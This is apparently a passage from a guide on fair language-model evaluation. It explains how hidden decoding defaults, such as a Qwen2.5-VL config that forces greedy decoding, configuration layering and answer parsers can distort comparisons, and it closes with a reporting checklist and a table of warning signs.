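ywang96 (2025), a member of the vLLM project, traced one user's problem to such a file. The file for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, set top-p to 0.001 and top-k to 1. With top-k at 1, only the most probable token remains, so the model decodes greedily at any temperature. An evaluator who requested temperature 1 for this model and for a competitor could have compared greedy decoding with sampling without knowing it.

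A run's written settings can also mislead. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type* sets temperature to 1.0, which suggests sampling, but it also sets top-k to 1 and turns on a greedy option. The UK AI Security Institute's *Task Configuration* explains that users of its evaluation tool, Inspect, can set temperature, top-p and similar values at every layer of the configuration, so the task file alone may not show what a run used. Lighteval tasks can include a grammar for constrained decoding, but Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation* notes that only some of the programs that run the models support it.

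Leaderboards also have their own rules for reading answers. Sakai and colleagues checked the code of two Japanese evaluation projects and found that Nejumi assigns an unreadable answer an arbitrary label, which may be correct by chance, while llm-jp-eval marks it wrong. A third project has the model rate each answer option and generates no text, so decoding can't affect its scores.

It is safest to record, separately for each model, the settings that reach it after the software has combined them all. Sending one open-ended prompt ten times at the intended settings can also catch a run that is greedy by mistake. Ten identical long answers at temperature 1 suggest that sampling is off.

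### What to report and what to look for

A report of a model comparison should include:

- the exact version and numerical precision of each model, and the dates of any runs on a commercial service;
- the final decoding settings for each model, including those left at their defaults and the order in which the software applied them;
- any constraint, with its grammar and the name and version of the tool that enforced it;
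- the length limit, the share of outputs that reached it and the parse rate, for each model;
- the number of outputs per item and how the evaluator scored or chose among them;
- the full prompt and the answer parser;
- how the evaluator picked the settings, how many they tried for each model and on which items;
- the number of items and, if items are related, the number of groups;
- each gap with its paired interval, and the number of pairs and regimes tested;
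- the score on every item, so that others can repeat the tests.

Miller also recommends reporting the correlation between two models' item scores, which lets readers calculate the paired error themselves.

Many published tables omit most of this. The following signs suggest that the authors didn't control decoding, or that a change of rank may not be real.

| Sign in the table or its notes | What may have happened |
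|---|---|
| Some scores come from the developers' own announcements | Each developer used a different regime |
| The notes mention only "default settings" | The defaults came from each model's own file |
| The notes give a temperature but no top-p, top-k or sampling switch | The runs may have been greedy, or the models' files may have supplied different values |
| One model has a constraint, a vote or several attempts, and its rival has a single plain output | The gap includes the benefit of the extra help |
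| The authors tuned their own method and ran the others once | The search itself gave their method an advantage |
| A capable model scores near zero or at the level of guessing | The parser or the constraint failed on that model |
| The error bars come only from repeated runs on a small benchmark | The bars leave out the choice of items |
| A new leader is ahead by less than two standard errors | The change of rank could be luck |
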